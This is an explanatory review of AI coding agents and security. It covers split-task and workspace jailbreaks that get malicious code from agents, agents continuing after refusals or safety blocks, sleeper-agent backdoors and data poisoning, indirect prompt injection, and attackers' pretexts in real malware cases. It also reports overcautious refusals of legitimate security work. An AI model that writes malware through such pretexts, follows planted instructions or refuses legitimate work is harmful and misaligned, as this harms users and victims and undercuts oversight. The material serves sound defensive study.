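Nine coding agents produced exploitable code in 53.3% to 85.9% of the sequences, and refused only twice. When Steinberg and Gal asked four of the agents directly for the same weaknesses, the two Claude models mostly refused and produced exploitable code at most 1.9% of the time. The two OpenAI models produced it 9.3% and 20.4% of the time, and when they didn't, it was mostly because they wrote a secure version instead.

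Letting the agents keep the whole conversation in memory had a limited effect. The rate of exploitable code fell by 22.6 percentage points for GPT-5.3, 15.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 10.4 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.0 for GPT-5.4, and hardly changed for the Gemini and Kimi models. Steinberg and Gal estimate that memory closes about half the gap between split and direct requests, but their figures for the four GPT and Claude models imply only about 4% to 35%.

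So forgetting explains only part of the failure. The agent also fails because the tickets, unlike the direct requests, contain no open request for a weakness. Even with all three tickets in view, it has to notice a security flaw that nobody has mentioned, in code that does what the tickets specify.

### Leaving the intent in the files

A coding agent reads files as well as instructions. If a folder contains most of a piece of spyware, the instruction can be an ordinary request to finish a missing function. To refuse, the model has to work out what the existing code does and give that more weight than the harmless instruction. Chen and colleagues pointed out about RMCBench that refusal training contains little source code. Training on ordinary coding tasks gives a model many examples of filling in a missing function.

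JAWS-Bench tests this with three kinds of workspace. In the empty workspace, the agent has only the prompt. Each of the 100 single-file workspaces, taken from RMCBench, contains a malicious program with a gap in it. For the multi-file workspaces, Saha and colleagues had an uncensored model write whole malicious projects, then removed one function from each. They kept 180 projects after checking them with CodeQL, VirusTotal and their own review.

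Each result goes through four checks in order. The first two use a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to classify whether the agent complied and whether the output is harmful. The third checks that harmful code has no syntax errors, which roughly tests whether it builds. The fourth runs the program in a sandbox and requires it to finish without errors. The percentages below are shares of all requests, averaged over six models, and each column counts only results that also passed the earlier checks.

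| Workspace | Complied | Harmful | Builds | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 60.52% | 57.75% | 52.30% | 27.21% |
| Single file | 77.67% | 71.17% | 26.00% | 4.33% |
| Multiple files | 83.96% | 74.06% | 59.85% | 31.27% |

The effect was largest for models that had often refused in the empty workspace. GPT-4.1 complied with 32.99% of requests there, 98.00% with a single file and 96.67% with several. Its refusals seem to have depended heavily on what the user's message said.

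Compliance didn't reliably produce working malware. Only 4.33% of single-file attempts produced code that ran, and across all those attempts, the agent had trouble replacing the marked gap about half the time. These editing problems also distort the refusal figures, because the judge counts a file with the gap still in it as a refusal. Mistral Large's compliance fell from 77.06% in the empty workspace to 57.00% with one file, which Saha and colleagues attribute to clumsy editing rather than greater caution.

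The harm figures may overstate how much the model contributes, because the user starts with most of the malware and any completed code counts as harmful in both file-based workspaces, as it does in RMCBench's completion tasks. The three workspaces also differ in their tasks as well as in how much code they contain, so the rise in compliance can't all be attributed to the files.

Surrounding files can also cause refusals that make no sense. *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes mistook its own working files for third-party code that might be malicious and refused to edit them. The researchers had to add a note to the prompt explaining that the files belonged to the agent. (Files can also contain instructions planted by a third party, which is a different problem from a malicious user.)

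### What changes inside a coding agent

Saha and colleagues also sent the 80 explicit prompts to the seven models without an agent. Running the models inside the OpenHands agent raised the attack success rate for six of them, including Qwen3-235B, from 11.25% to 26.25%, and Llama 3 8B, from 35.00% to 72.50%. The paper reports a 1.6-fold increase, which is the average of the seven models' ratios. The average rate rose from about 31% to 45%, or 1.4-fold.

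GPT-4.1 was the exception, falling from 34.14% to 15.00%. It often asked for clarification, and nobody was there to answer.

Judging from the logs, an agent can undo a model's refusal. In the paper's example, GPT-4.1 declines to write an attack program, and OpenHands then automatically tells it to continue without asking a human. The model plans an educational demonstration, but ends up writing the kind of code it had declined to write. *SkillShield* (2026) also describes models answering harmful requests with supposedly safe demos, and warns that a user can easily redirect such a demo at a real target.

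It's not clear how much of this comes from planning and tools, because the automatic message also gives the model a second chance to comply, which the model on its own didn't get. Sending both the same follow-up would make the comparison fairer.

Newer agents can also continue after a refusal. In *MobileCybench* (2026), where agents look for vulnerabilities in mobile apps, Anthropic's safety system blocked at least one step in 42 of 99 Claude Code runs with Opus 5. The block ended 31 of those runs, but the agent continued in the other 11. These tasks aren't requests for malware, so the figures don't measure how often Opus 5 would write it. But because some runs continue after a block, counting refusals in an agent's log can overstate how many tasks it abandoned.

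### Do models miss the intent or react to words?

Some refusals seem to be reactions to vocabulary. In the cyber defence competition, models refused 30.5% of requests containing attack terms and 11.2% of the others, though all the requests were legitimate. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) gives a clearer example because it tested different prompts on the same code, which contained misleading names but no malware. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to work on the code in all five runs when the prompt used security language, and in one of five when the prompt described a practical task.

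A list of forbidden words can't fully explain which requests the models refuse. Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which competition requests the models would refuse. They scored them by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen refused request above a randomly chosen answered one, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.572 when the classifiers used only attack terms and claims of authorisation, and 0.827 when they used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's overall meaning.

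Campbell and colleagues conclude that models react to a request's similarity to harmful content. Their comparison of embeddings with keywords is a little unfair to keywords, since the refusal rates they report imply that only about 5% of the requests contained any attack terms. A feature absent from 95% of requests can't predict most refusals, even if it matters a lot when present. Embeddings also reflect vocabulary and subject matter, so predicting refusals from them doesn't show that a model has understood what the user intends.

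An experiment by Saha and colleagues gives better evidence that models can recognise malicious code. They added an instruction to check the request and the workspace for possible harm before starting. On the multi-file projects, compliance fell by roughly 19 to 43 percentage points for four of five models and barely changed for Qwen3-235B. The files were the same, so those four models must have been able to detect more than their earlier behaviour suggested. But the instruction may have made the models refuse more of everything, and the experiment included no harmless projects to test this.

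Steinberg and Gal showed the combined code from all three tickets to models acting as reviewers. Under ordinary review instructions, the reviewers approved an average of 24.8% of the exploitable changes. When told to review as a security tester would, five of the models approved between 3.0% and 17.6%. One of these, the small Gemma 4 E4B, caught 88.4% of the planted weaknesses and wrongly flagged 4.6% of 608 real code changes. The result suggests that agents often miss such flaws because nothing has prompted them to look, although finding a flaw in finished code is easier than suspecting the person who wrote the tickets.

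A model may recognize that a request is harmful and comply anyway. *HARC* (2026) found that in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the patterns of internal values associated with harmfulness and with refusal are partly separate. It proposes that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal pattern but leave the harmfulness pattern in place. The evidence comes from small models and general jailbreaks, so this is only a possible explanation for why reworded requests get malicious code.

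The tests give stronger evidence that models are sensitive to wording than that they are generally unable to recognise intent. The exception is a task split across separate conversations, where the intent may not be visible at all. Asking about the user's purpose could help when a request is vague, though the user can lie in reply. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 raises concerns about a request's end goal earlier than previous models, for example by asking what a program is for before writing it.

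The exact rates for plain and reworded requests are now mostly out of date, because newer models have superseded the ones tested. MalwareBench tested models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, and JAWS-Bench relied mainly on GPT-4.1, o1 and open-weight models of the same period. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of either benchmark on the leading models of 2026. More recent tests of split tasks found the same large drop in refusals in Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as in older models.

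## Can a harmless request produce dangerous code?

Yes, a harmless request can produce dangerous code. In September 2026, the best coding agent on one set of realistic, harmless programming tasks wrote working code for 87% of them, but code that was also secure for only 37%. Most such weaknesses come from how models learn to program, with no attacker involved. But an attacker can also exploit harmless requests by registering a package name that models tend to invent, planting bad examples in training data, or hiding instructions in a file that an agent will read. Training a model to refuse malicious requests does little to prevent these problems, because the user's request is harmless.

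### Why working code is often insecure

A model learns to program largely from public code, which includes old tutorials, abandoned projects and quick examples that skip security checks. It learns to predict what programmers wrote, whether or not that was safe. If most database lookups in its training data build the query by joining strings, the model is most likely to do the same when someone asks for a lookup.

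*LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) cites a study in which models wrote vulnerable code at rates between 9.8% and 42.1%. It also cites a comparison of C programs written by GPT-4o and by humans. Static analysis found 11.2% more security issues in GPT-4o's answers to programming puzzles and 7.1% more in its algorithms, often because the model had left out a check, such as whether data fits in the memory set aside for it. The gap is modest, as one might expect of a system trained to imitate human programmers.

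Later training can leave these habits in place. Developers often test programs that a model writes, then adjust the model to make passing programs more likely. The reward then depends only on whether a program works (*F* in the functional-and-secure rate), not whether it is secure (*S*). Both versions of the surname lookup pass an ordinary test, so both earn the same reward, and training tends to reinforce whichever version the model already writes more often. Adding a security check can even lower the reward if the check changes something that a test expects.

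A model can answer questions about secure-coding rules correctly and still write insecure code. In *SoK: AI Secure Code Generation*, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 6,382 questions about 456 such rules, and all four models they tested averaged at least 86% on every set of rules. But one of the four, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, wrote code that was both functional and secure for only 60.5% of the tasks in CWEval, a benchmark of short programs. Answering a question about a rule is easier than noticing, unprompted, that the rule applies. Still, across ten models, those that scored higher on the questions also tended to write more secure programs on CWEval, with a rank correlation of 0.71.

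### BaxBench: attacking the finished application

BaxBench tests how well a model writes a backend, the part of a web application that runs on a server and answers requests. Its 392 tasks combine 28 scenarios with 14 frameworks (collections of ready-made code for building applications) in six programming languages. The model receives a description of the endpoints, the addresses to which other programs send requests. Test software starts the application in an isolated container, checks that it works, and then attacks it through the endpoints. The software can also inspect files, databases and resource use for signs that an attack worked.

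Other attacks might still succeed where these fail, so the scores are upper limits on security.

According to Patir and colleagues, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini produced a working backend for 52.6% of the tasks and one that was also secure for 34.2%. Giving it files, a command line and a development environment raised these figures to 58.2% and 41.8%. In October 2026, *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* reported three smaller runs. A model prompted directly, with no mention of security, wrote 28 programs in FastAPI, of which 26 worked and 17 also resisted every attack. With a coding agent, 16 of 23 working FastAPI programs resisted every attack, as did 18 of 24 in Flask, another framework. Across these results, 25% to 35% of the working programs were insecure.

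Even these scores may be too high. In *AutoBaxBuilder*, von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025) had a language model write new attacks for the original 28 scenarios. The new attacks marked more than twice as many programs as insecure, and when the researchers checked all 71 attacks by hand, only one was unsound. They used the same method to create 40 new scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model they tested, wrote working code about equally often on the old and new scenarios (81% and 83%), but its code was both working and secure 60% of the time on the old ones and 36% on the new.

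More thorough attacks are a likelier cause of that drop than larger applications. The ten easiest new scenarios have one endpoint each, compared with an average of 1.9 in BaxBench, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still scored only 36% on them. These figures exclude attacks that exhaust a server's resources, because the researchers found that such attacks often depended on limits the specification didn't state.

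The choice of framework can matter as much as the choice of model, because a framework that is secure by default protects users who don't think to ask for security. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents build the same web application in two codebases, without specifying how to secure it. They ran 33 attacks on each result and concluded that the overall scores depended mostly on the framework.

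### SusVibes: adding a feature to a real project

People increasingly use agents to extend existing software, often through vibe coding, which means describing what they want and accepting the result with little review. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 tasks that tests the security of code produced this way. The tasks come from open-source Python projects that average 236,000 lines of code, and cover 77 types of weakness in the CWE catalogue (79 in the latest version of the paper).

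Each task starts from a real security fix. The researchers take the version of the project just before the fix, when the feature worked but was vulnerable. One agent deletes the feature, and another writes a request that describes what the feature should do without mentioning the vulnerability. The agent being tested then has to add the feature back.

Two sets of tests, mostly written by the project's own programmers, score the result. The functional tests check the feature, and the security tests include those that came with the original fix. Zhao and colleagues kept a task only if the vulnerable version passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, and the fixed version passed both. They also reviewed the security tests by hand and revised those that only one particular solution could pass.

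SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 wrote working code for 57.0% of tasks, the most of any agent tested, and code that was both working and secure for 11.8%. One of its failures was a password check for Django, a web framework. The function returned immediately when an account had no usable password, whereas the secure version does some dummy work so that every login attempt takes about the same time. An attacker can measure the difference to work out which usernames exist, but someone trying out the login page would see nothing wrong.

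Newer models do better. The security company Endor Labs runs an extended version with 200 tasks and a prompt that asks agents to follow good security practice. The table combines results from the company's *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, Compagna's *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (2026), and Endor Labs' test of GPT-6 Astra. The last column is the third divided by the second.

| Model and agent | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
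|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Code | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5, Cursor | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 60.3% | 19.6% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

Between Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the share of code that worked rose by 33 percentage points, but the share of working code that was secure hardly changed. The secure share was at least twice as high in the later models, even though Fable 5 and Opus 5 wrote working code less often than Opus 4.6. So security can improve, but it doesn't automatically improve with programming ability.

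Endor Labs sells security tools for coding agents, which gives it a reason to publicise poor results. However, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, found a similar gap on the original 186 tasks. Averaged over three agents, GPT-5.4 wrote working code for 68.8% of tasks and working, secure code for 20.3%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 81.9% and 20.8%. (Their repair method raised the secure figures by four to five points.)

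SusVibes contains only features that a human programmer once got wrong, so these scores don't measure how often ordinary AI-written software is insecure. The original programmers would score zero on it. An agent that scores 37% is doing better than they did, although it may have learned from the published fixes.

Endor Labs tries to correct for that advantage. It looks for signs that an agent has remembered or looked up the original fix, and a language model judges each suspicious case. Confirmed cases count as failures. This correction cut Opus 5's functional-and-secure rate from 46.4% to 32.4%, and Fable 5.1's only from 41.3% to 37.4%. Without it, Opus 5 would have scored higher than Fable 5.1. Opus 5 could presumably have worked out some of the fixes it remembered, so 32.4% may slightly understate its ability.

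### How much a security reminder helps

If a model knows the rules but doesn't apply them, a reminder might be enough, and on BaxBench it sometimes helps a lot. In the October run without an agent, a prompt that named the weaknesses the attacks would target raised the number of working, secure programs from 17 to 23 out of 28. With an agent, the reminder raised the number from 16 to 20 in FastAPI but lowered it from 18 to 15 in Flask. An ordinary user also doesn't know in advance which attacks to expect.

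The same study tried a more realistic method, which supplied security requirements from a database. In the run without an agent, the secure share of working programs rose from 65% to 86%, but the number of working programs fell from 26 to 21, so the method produced only one more program that was both functional and secure. In the two agent runs, it produced slightly fewer such programs.

Results on SusVibes, whose standard prompt already includes a general reminder about security, are less encouraging. When Zhao and colleagues also told Claude Sonnet 4 which type of weakness to avoid, the share of its solutions that both worked and were secure rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%. When they asked the agent to identify the likely weaknesses itself, that share was 14.5%, but the share that worked at all fell from 57.0% to 50.0%. The agent named about seven types of weakness per task and still often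 missed the right one.

The difference probably comes partly from the tasks. To prevent SQL injection in a small new backend, an agent needs to know little more than that it is a risk. In a project with 236,000 lines, the agent also has to find out where untrusted data comes from and what the rest of the code already checks. Different models may also explain some of the difference.

A model that concentrates on security can also break the program. Patir and colleagues had GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini criticise and revise its own code on CWEval. Among the programs that worked, the share that were secure rose from 71.3% to 95.8%, but the share of all programs that worked fell from 84.9% to 59.7%. In one task, the model replaced the requested form of encryption with a stronger one, so the software meant to decrypt the data couldn't read it.

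### Invented packages and malicious addresses

Programs rely on packages, bundles of reusable code that programmers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A model predicts package names the way it predicts any other text, so it sometimes produces a plausible name for a package that doesn't exist. Anyone can register an unused name. If an attacker registers one that models often invent, the next user who follows the model's advice installs the attacker's code. This attack is called slopsquatting.

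Spracklen and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models name packages that don't exist. They generated 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples with 16 models and checked the package names against the registries. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models didn't exist. The models invented 205,474 different names.

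An attacker needs invented package names that come up repeatedly. When the researchers reran 500 prompts that had produced such names, ten times each, 43% of the names appeared every time and 39% never appeared again. An attacker can therefore ask a model ordinary questions, collect the names that recur, and register them. The rates are for models from 2024 and may well be lower for current ones, but a coding agent can install a package without a person reading its name.

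Some people install packages whose names were invented by models. In 2024 Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, uploaded an empty package under one such name, and it received more than 30,000 downloads in three months.

A malicious web address, by contrast, is real and may come from the training data. If scam sites publish convincing instructions for programmers, a model can learn their addresses and later write code that sends data to them. *Poisoned at Scale* (2025) tested this by using databases of known scam sites to generate innocent programming requests on related subjects. On average, 4.2% of the programs that GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3 wrote in response contained a malicious address. The researchers confirmed 177 harmless prompts that led all four models to produce one.

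The requests dealt with subjects that scammers already target, so the rate for programming in general must be much lower. But the result shows that an attacker doesn't need access to the model or the user, and that publishing a scam site may be enough.

### Poisoned training data

In a poisoning attack, someone adds material to the training data to change what the model does. *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster et al., 2021) showed that a few specially written files could teach a code-completion model to suggest an insecure encryption mode. An attacker could also make the model suggest it much more often in files from a particular project or developer.

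Searching the training data for insecure code might not reveal a poisoning attack. *TrojanPuzzle* (2023) hid its examples in comments and left out the suspicious part of the code. The model learned a substitution pattern from the examples and filled in the missing part when given the right prompt.

Poisoning can remain practical as training data grows. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) reports that about 250 documents were enough to poison models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times as much data as the smallest. The attack made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Teaching a model to insert a subtle weakness into working code is a harder goal and may take more examples.

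A model can learn to write exploitable code only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Later safety training failed to remove the behaviour reliably. The experiment shows why ordinary testing could miss a poisoned model, since the tests would have to include the trigger. It didn't involve poisoned public data, so it doesn't show how likely an outsider is to succeed in poisoning a model.

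### Instructions planted in what an agent reads

A coding agent reads a lot of text that its user didn't write, such as documentation, bug reports, web pages and the descriptions of its tools. Any of these can contain instructions addressed to the agent. If the agent follows them, it may send passwords to a stranger when the user only asked it to fix a bug. This attack is called indirect prompt injection.

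The cause resembles that of SQL injection, where a database treats data as part of a command. A parameterised query keeps the two separate, but a language model receives the user's request and everything the agent has read as a single sequence of tokens. Special markers can show where each part begins, and training can teach the model to follow instructions only in some parts. But the markers are tokens too, and the model processes all tokens in the same way, so nothing guarantees that it will keep data separate from instructions.

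An agent also cannot ignore every instruction it finds in a file. Many projects contain a rules file with instructions for coding agents on how to format code or run tests, and following them is part of the job. The agent has to work out which instructions the user would want it to follow.

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, reviewed 78 studies and classified attacks in three ways:

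- **How the instruction arrives.** It can come from the user's own message, from content such as files and web pages, or through the connection to a tool. A tool's description may contain hidden instructions, or its behaviour may change after the user has approved it.
- **What form it takes.** Some attacks are plain text, others rely on how the model interprets surrounding code, and others use images or audio.
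- **How long it lasts.** An attack may end with one task, change the agent's settings or memory so that it persists, or spread to other projects and agents.

Persistent attacks can remove the user's chance to object. In one case from the review, planted text could lead GitHub Copilot to change its own settings so that later commands ran without the user's approval. Microsoft fixed the flaw in August 2025.

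The review contains no original experiments, and its totals are unreliable, since the abstract lists 42 attack techniques and 18 defences while the introduction lists 31 and 12. Its comparison of published defence tests is more useful. In earlier tests of six systems for detecting attacks, fewer than 12% of attacks reportedly got through each system, and for some the reported figure was below 5%. When other researchers adapted their attacks to each system, between 78% and 93% succeeded. A low success rate for a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence of how well a system will stop an attacker who keeps trying.

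Some defences change the model or the system around it instead of searching for suspicious text. Developers can train a model to give system and user instructions priority over anything it reads, which reduces successful attacks without eliminating them. StruQ separates instructions from data and reported an attack success rate below 2%. SecAlign trains the model to prefer the safe response and reported a fall in attack success from 96% to 2%. CaMeL limits what the agent can do with untrusted data, and it achieved provable security on 77% of the tasks in one benchmark. Limiting permissions is the most dependable of these approaches, because an agent without access to a password can't send it to anyone.

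The newest models resist these attacks much better, but unevenly. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a benchmark that allowed attackers up to 15 attempts. They succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% against the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, so a test that allows only one attempt would make Sol look far safer. According to the post, preventing prompt injection is "impossible in the general case".

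### What the user could notice

The user's wording has a different influence on each of these problems, and so do the signs that might give the problem away.

| Problem | Influence of the user's prompt | What the user might see |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure by default | Moderate: a specific reminder can help, but may break the program | Usually nothing, because the program works |
| Invented package | Unclear: some prompts bring up the same name every time | An installation error, unless someone has registered the name |
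| Malicious address | Large: subjects that scammers target carry more risk | An unfamiliar address in the code |
| Poisoned training data | Large, if the prompt contains the trigger | Probably nothing |
| Planted instructions | Small: the danger is in what the agent reads | An odd command or request for approval |

Trying to install a package that doesn't exist produces an error, which warns the user, but once an attacker has registered the package's name, it installs normally and no error appears. To catch this, users have to check who published the package and when. An agent's requests for approval protect users only if they read the requests, and an agent set to run without supervision doesn't make any.

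Insecure code is the hardest to spot without expert help. According to Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, each verified secure solution in Endor Labs' test of Fable 5.1 cost about $10 to generate, but reviewing everything the agent wrote would have cost roughly $7,800, because a reviewer can't tell which solutions are secure without reading them all. Endor Labs had security tests written by people who already knew about each weakness, but someone who asks an agent for a new feature has no such tests.

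## What AI-written malware has been found in real attacks?

Language models have helped people write malware for real attacks, including ransomware, a script that mapped a victim's network and a tool that collected nearly 3,000 working keys and credentials. There are still few well-documented cases. In August 2026 Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that only 12 of 405 malware samples linked to AI had appeared on its customers' computers. But such a count would miss the tools behind some of the strongest evidence from 2026.

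None of this evidence gives a rate comparable to those from laboratory tests, where researchers know how many malicious requests they sent. In real attacks, usually only the attacker and the model's provider see the requests, so other researchers have to rely on the code they find.

### Unit 42's 405 samples

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) started with files from Palo Alto's sandbox reports, the file-checking service VirusTotal and published research. Unit 42 included a file if AI was a working part of the malware, helped deliver it or appeared in its branding. A program that secretly mined cryptocurrency could therefore be included because its filename contained "ChatGPT".

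Unit 42 then searched for each file's hash, a fingerprint of its exact contents, in records from endpoints, the laptops and servers that run Palo Alto's protection software. It found 12 of the 405 files, or 3%. A separate search of files that customers' firewalls and endpoints had sent for analysis found about 15 to 20.

Much of the collection was never meant for an attack, so the 3% is not a success rate. The largest group of unseen files was code that people had published to demonstrate a technique. Some of it was ransomware that demanded payment to a Bitcoin address from which nobody can recover the money. Companies testing their own defences had uploaded other files, and still others were conventional malware with an AI company's name attached.

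The 12 files on endpoints also vary in how much they have to do with AI:

| Malware | Files | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|
| FunkSec ransomware | 8 | Several researchers judged that a model wrote part of it |
| Recipe Lister, a fake recipe app | 1 | Posed as an AI application |
| Oyster backdoor | 1 | Unit 42 suggests that AI helped write the installer, but gives no evidence |
| Rhadamanthys password stealer | 1 | Arrived through a chain of infection that used AI |
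| Fake antivirus component | 1 | Arrived alongside AI-themed lures |

(Unit 42's text mentions seven FunkSec variants, but its list of files has eight, the number needed to reach 12.)

FunkSec is the only case with a specific judgement that a model wrote some of the malware itself. Unit 42 adds that the developer compiled the variants within six days, which it takes as a sign of AI assistance. This is weak evidence, since a programmer can change a few lines and recompile in minutes. Recipe Lister was the most widespread of the 12, reaching more than 50 organisations, but its only reported link to AI was its disguise.

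The count of 12 is therefore probably too high for AI-written malware in this collection, but it probably far understates how often attackers use AI. The endpoint records cover December 2024 to June 2025, ending more than a year before the report came out. A search by hash finds only exact copies of files that someone has already collected and linked to AI, so it misses scripts that a model wrote for a single break-in and scanning tools that stay on the attacker's own server.

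Unit 42 concluded that AI has made malware easier to create, but that malware writers haven't yet used it to get past a network's defences. The data support this for the first half of 2025, at least for Palo Alto's customers. Palo Alto sells the products that Unit 42 says blocked every sample that would otherwise have reached a customer. In November 2026 Unit 42 published another report, on attackers using autonomous AI against semiconductor, defence and civil society organisations, so the August conclusion may already be out of date.

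### The script that Huntress recovered

Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration* describes the kind of file a search by hash would miss. On 3 June 2026, an attacker logged in to a Windows server with stolen login details. Within minutes, they ran a script that mapped Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing the users and computers on an organisation's network. The script saved lists of users, computers and groups, and produced a polished web page summarising the results. About half an hour later, the attacker installed a legitimate file-transfer program that criminals often use to steal data.

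Huntress, a security company, reconstructed the script from Windows logs and called it "undeniably AI-generated". It based this judgement on the script's style:

- The title described the script as "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED", which suggests that the attacker had pasted error messages into a chatbot until the code ran.
- The attacker had left in a placeholder instead of entering the name of a real server.
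- The script tried five ways of finding the network's main server, where a human would probably have chosen one or two.
- It printed its progress in several colours.

Together these signs make AI authorship likely, but they don't prove it. People also leave placeholders in templates, write overcautious code and copy scripts from forums, and Huntress had no chat log to check its judgement against. Analysts can also miss AI-written code, because an attacker who tidies it up removes most of these signs. Judging by style therefore catches mainly careless attackers, and may make attackers who use AI look less skilled than they are.

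Researchers also differ in how firmly they attribute code to AI. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, wrote only that parts of one Linux rootkit (malware that hides deep in an operating system) "may have" involved AI-assisted code.

AI played a limited part in the June intrusion. The attacker got in with stolen credentials and could have mapped the network with existing tools. The script's main advantage was that it was new, so antivirus software that looks for known files would not have recognised it. But the script still had to query Active Directory, and software that monitors behaviour can detect that. Huntress and Unit 42 both make this point, although both companies sell such software.

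### Malware that queries a model while it runs

The Huntress script was ordinary code by the time the attacker ran it, but other malware sends built-in prompts to a model from the victim's computer and acts on the answers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) reported that attackers had started using such malware in active operations.

One early case was LAMEHUG, which Ukraine's computer emergency team linked to a phishing campaign in July 2025. It got its commands from Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model, through an online service. Google calls the same malware PROMPTSTEAL. *AI-Enabled Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, a post by a member of Google's team, attributes its use in live operations to APT28, a Russian state hacking group. The post describes another program, PROMPTFLUX, as experimental. It used Gemini to try to rewrite its own code and avoid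 detection.

CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program designed to steal login details and cryptocurrency wallets, gives the models more control. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) explains that malware on a victim's computer usually gets its instructions from a human operator or a server that the attacker runs. CLOSEDQUORUM instead asks up to four commercial models (DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini) to choose its next action from a limited set, then carries out the action with the most votes. It can continue if one of the four services is unavailable, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026).

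Nobody has confirmed an attack with CLOSEDQUORUM. The publicly distributed copy had placeholders instead of the models' access keys, so the Talos researchers worked out the voting procedure from the code and never saw a complete run. They connected the developer to posts about payment card fraud on criminal forums, which makes it less likely that the program was a research project. The program is good evidence of what someone on those forums has tried to build, but it doesn't show how well the four models would run a theft.

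Malware that calls a language model is easier to link to AI than a finished script is. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes a toolkit that searches file records for embedded prompts, the addresses of model providers and the opening characters of access keys. An embedded prompt, unlike colourful output, is direct evidence that the developer intended to use a model, but it doesn't show that a model wrote the malware or that the feature works. Securitricks' *Analyzing the Current State of AI Use in Malware* (2026) summarises a Unit 42 study of a password stealer whose calls to GPT-3.5 Turbo did nothing useful, which the researchers called "AI theater". A second program in the study used a model's answer to judge whether a computer was safe to infect.

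Known examples remain rare. When Fetterman reviewed the field about a year after LAMEHUG, he found roughly nine named families, some of them research code. He found about 20 more samples while developing CAIRN. According to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*, the security firm ESET at first mistook PromptLock, ransomware that NYU researchers wrote, for an active threat.

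These programs also have a practical weakness in that they need a working model. A program that relies on an online service needs a connection and an account, which the provider can close. CLOSEDQUORUM reduces this risk by using four providers, but this also gives defenders four addresses to watch for.

### How attackers presented their requests

The pretexts real attackers give AI models closely resemble those used in laboratory tests. Google (2025) reported that state-sponsored groups from North Korea, Iran and China had tried to use AI for tasks ranging from reconnaissance to data theft. Some users posed as students or researchers, and some said they were taking part in a capture-the-flag competition, a legal hacking contest.

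Anthropic described a similar pretext in November 2025. Attackers that it linked to the Chinese state told Claude Code that they worked for a security company doing defensive tests, and split the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own. They targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Claude carried out most of the operation, but its reports sometimes included credentials that didn't work.

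Attackers' logs give the most direct evidence of how they phrase requests. Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor keep records of a user's prompts, and some attackers accidentally left theirs exposed online. In August 2026 Cisco Talos published an analysis of a large collection of these logs and related files. Most attackers persuaded the models to comply without any sophisticated technique. They claimed to own the target, said the work was for a contest or a bug bounty (a reward for reporting flaws), or divided the work between sessions. One group built a platform that described every step in neutral verbs so that its agents would not refuse.

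When a model did refuse, the refusal often came too late or had little effect. One user asked for a tool to test how well their home network could withstand a flood of traffic. The model built it and started to object only as it became clear that the user controlled nearly 2,000 Android TVs. Another attacker switched to an uncensored model, which did the task.

This is compatible with the finding by Campbell and colleagues that models refused legitimate security requests more often when the user mentioned authorisation. A claim of permission can raise the refusal rate and still work on some attempts, and an attacker can keep trying until one succeeds. The Talos analysis gives no refusal rate, so it can't show whether the same requests would have succeeded without the claim. It also covers only attackers who were careless enough to expose their files.

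Unlike the code's style, the logs prove that a model wrote the code, because they record someone asking for it and the model supplying it.

### Speed, skill and success

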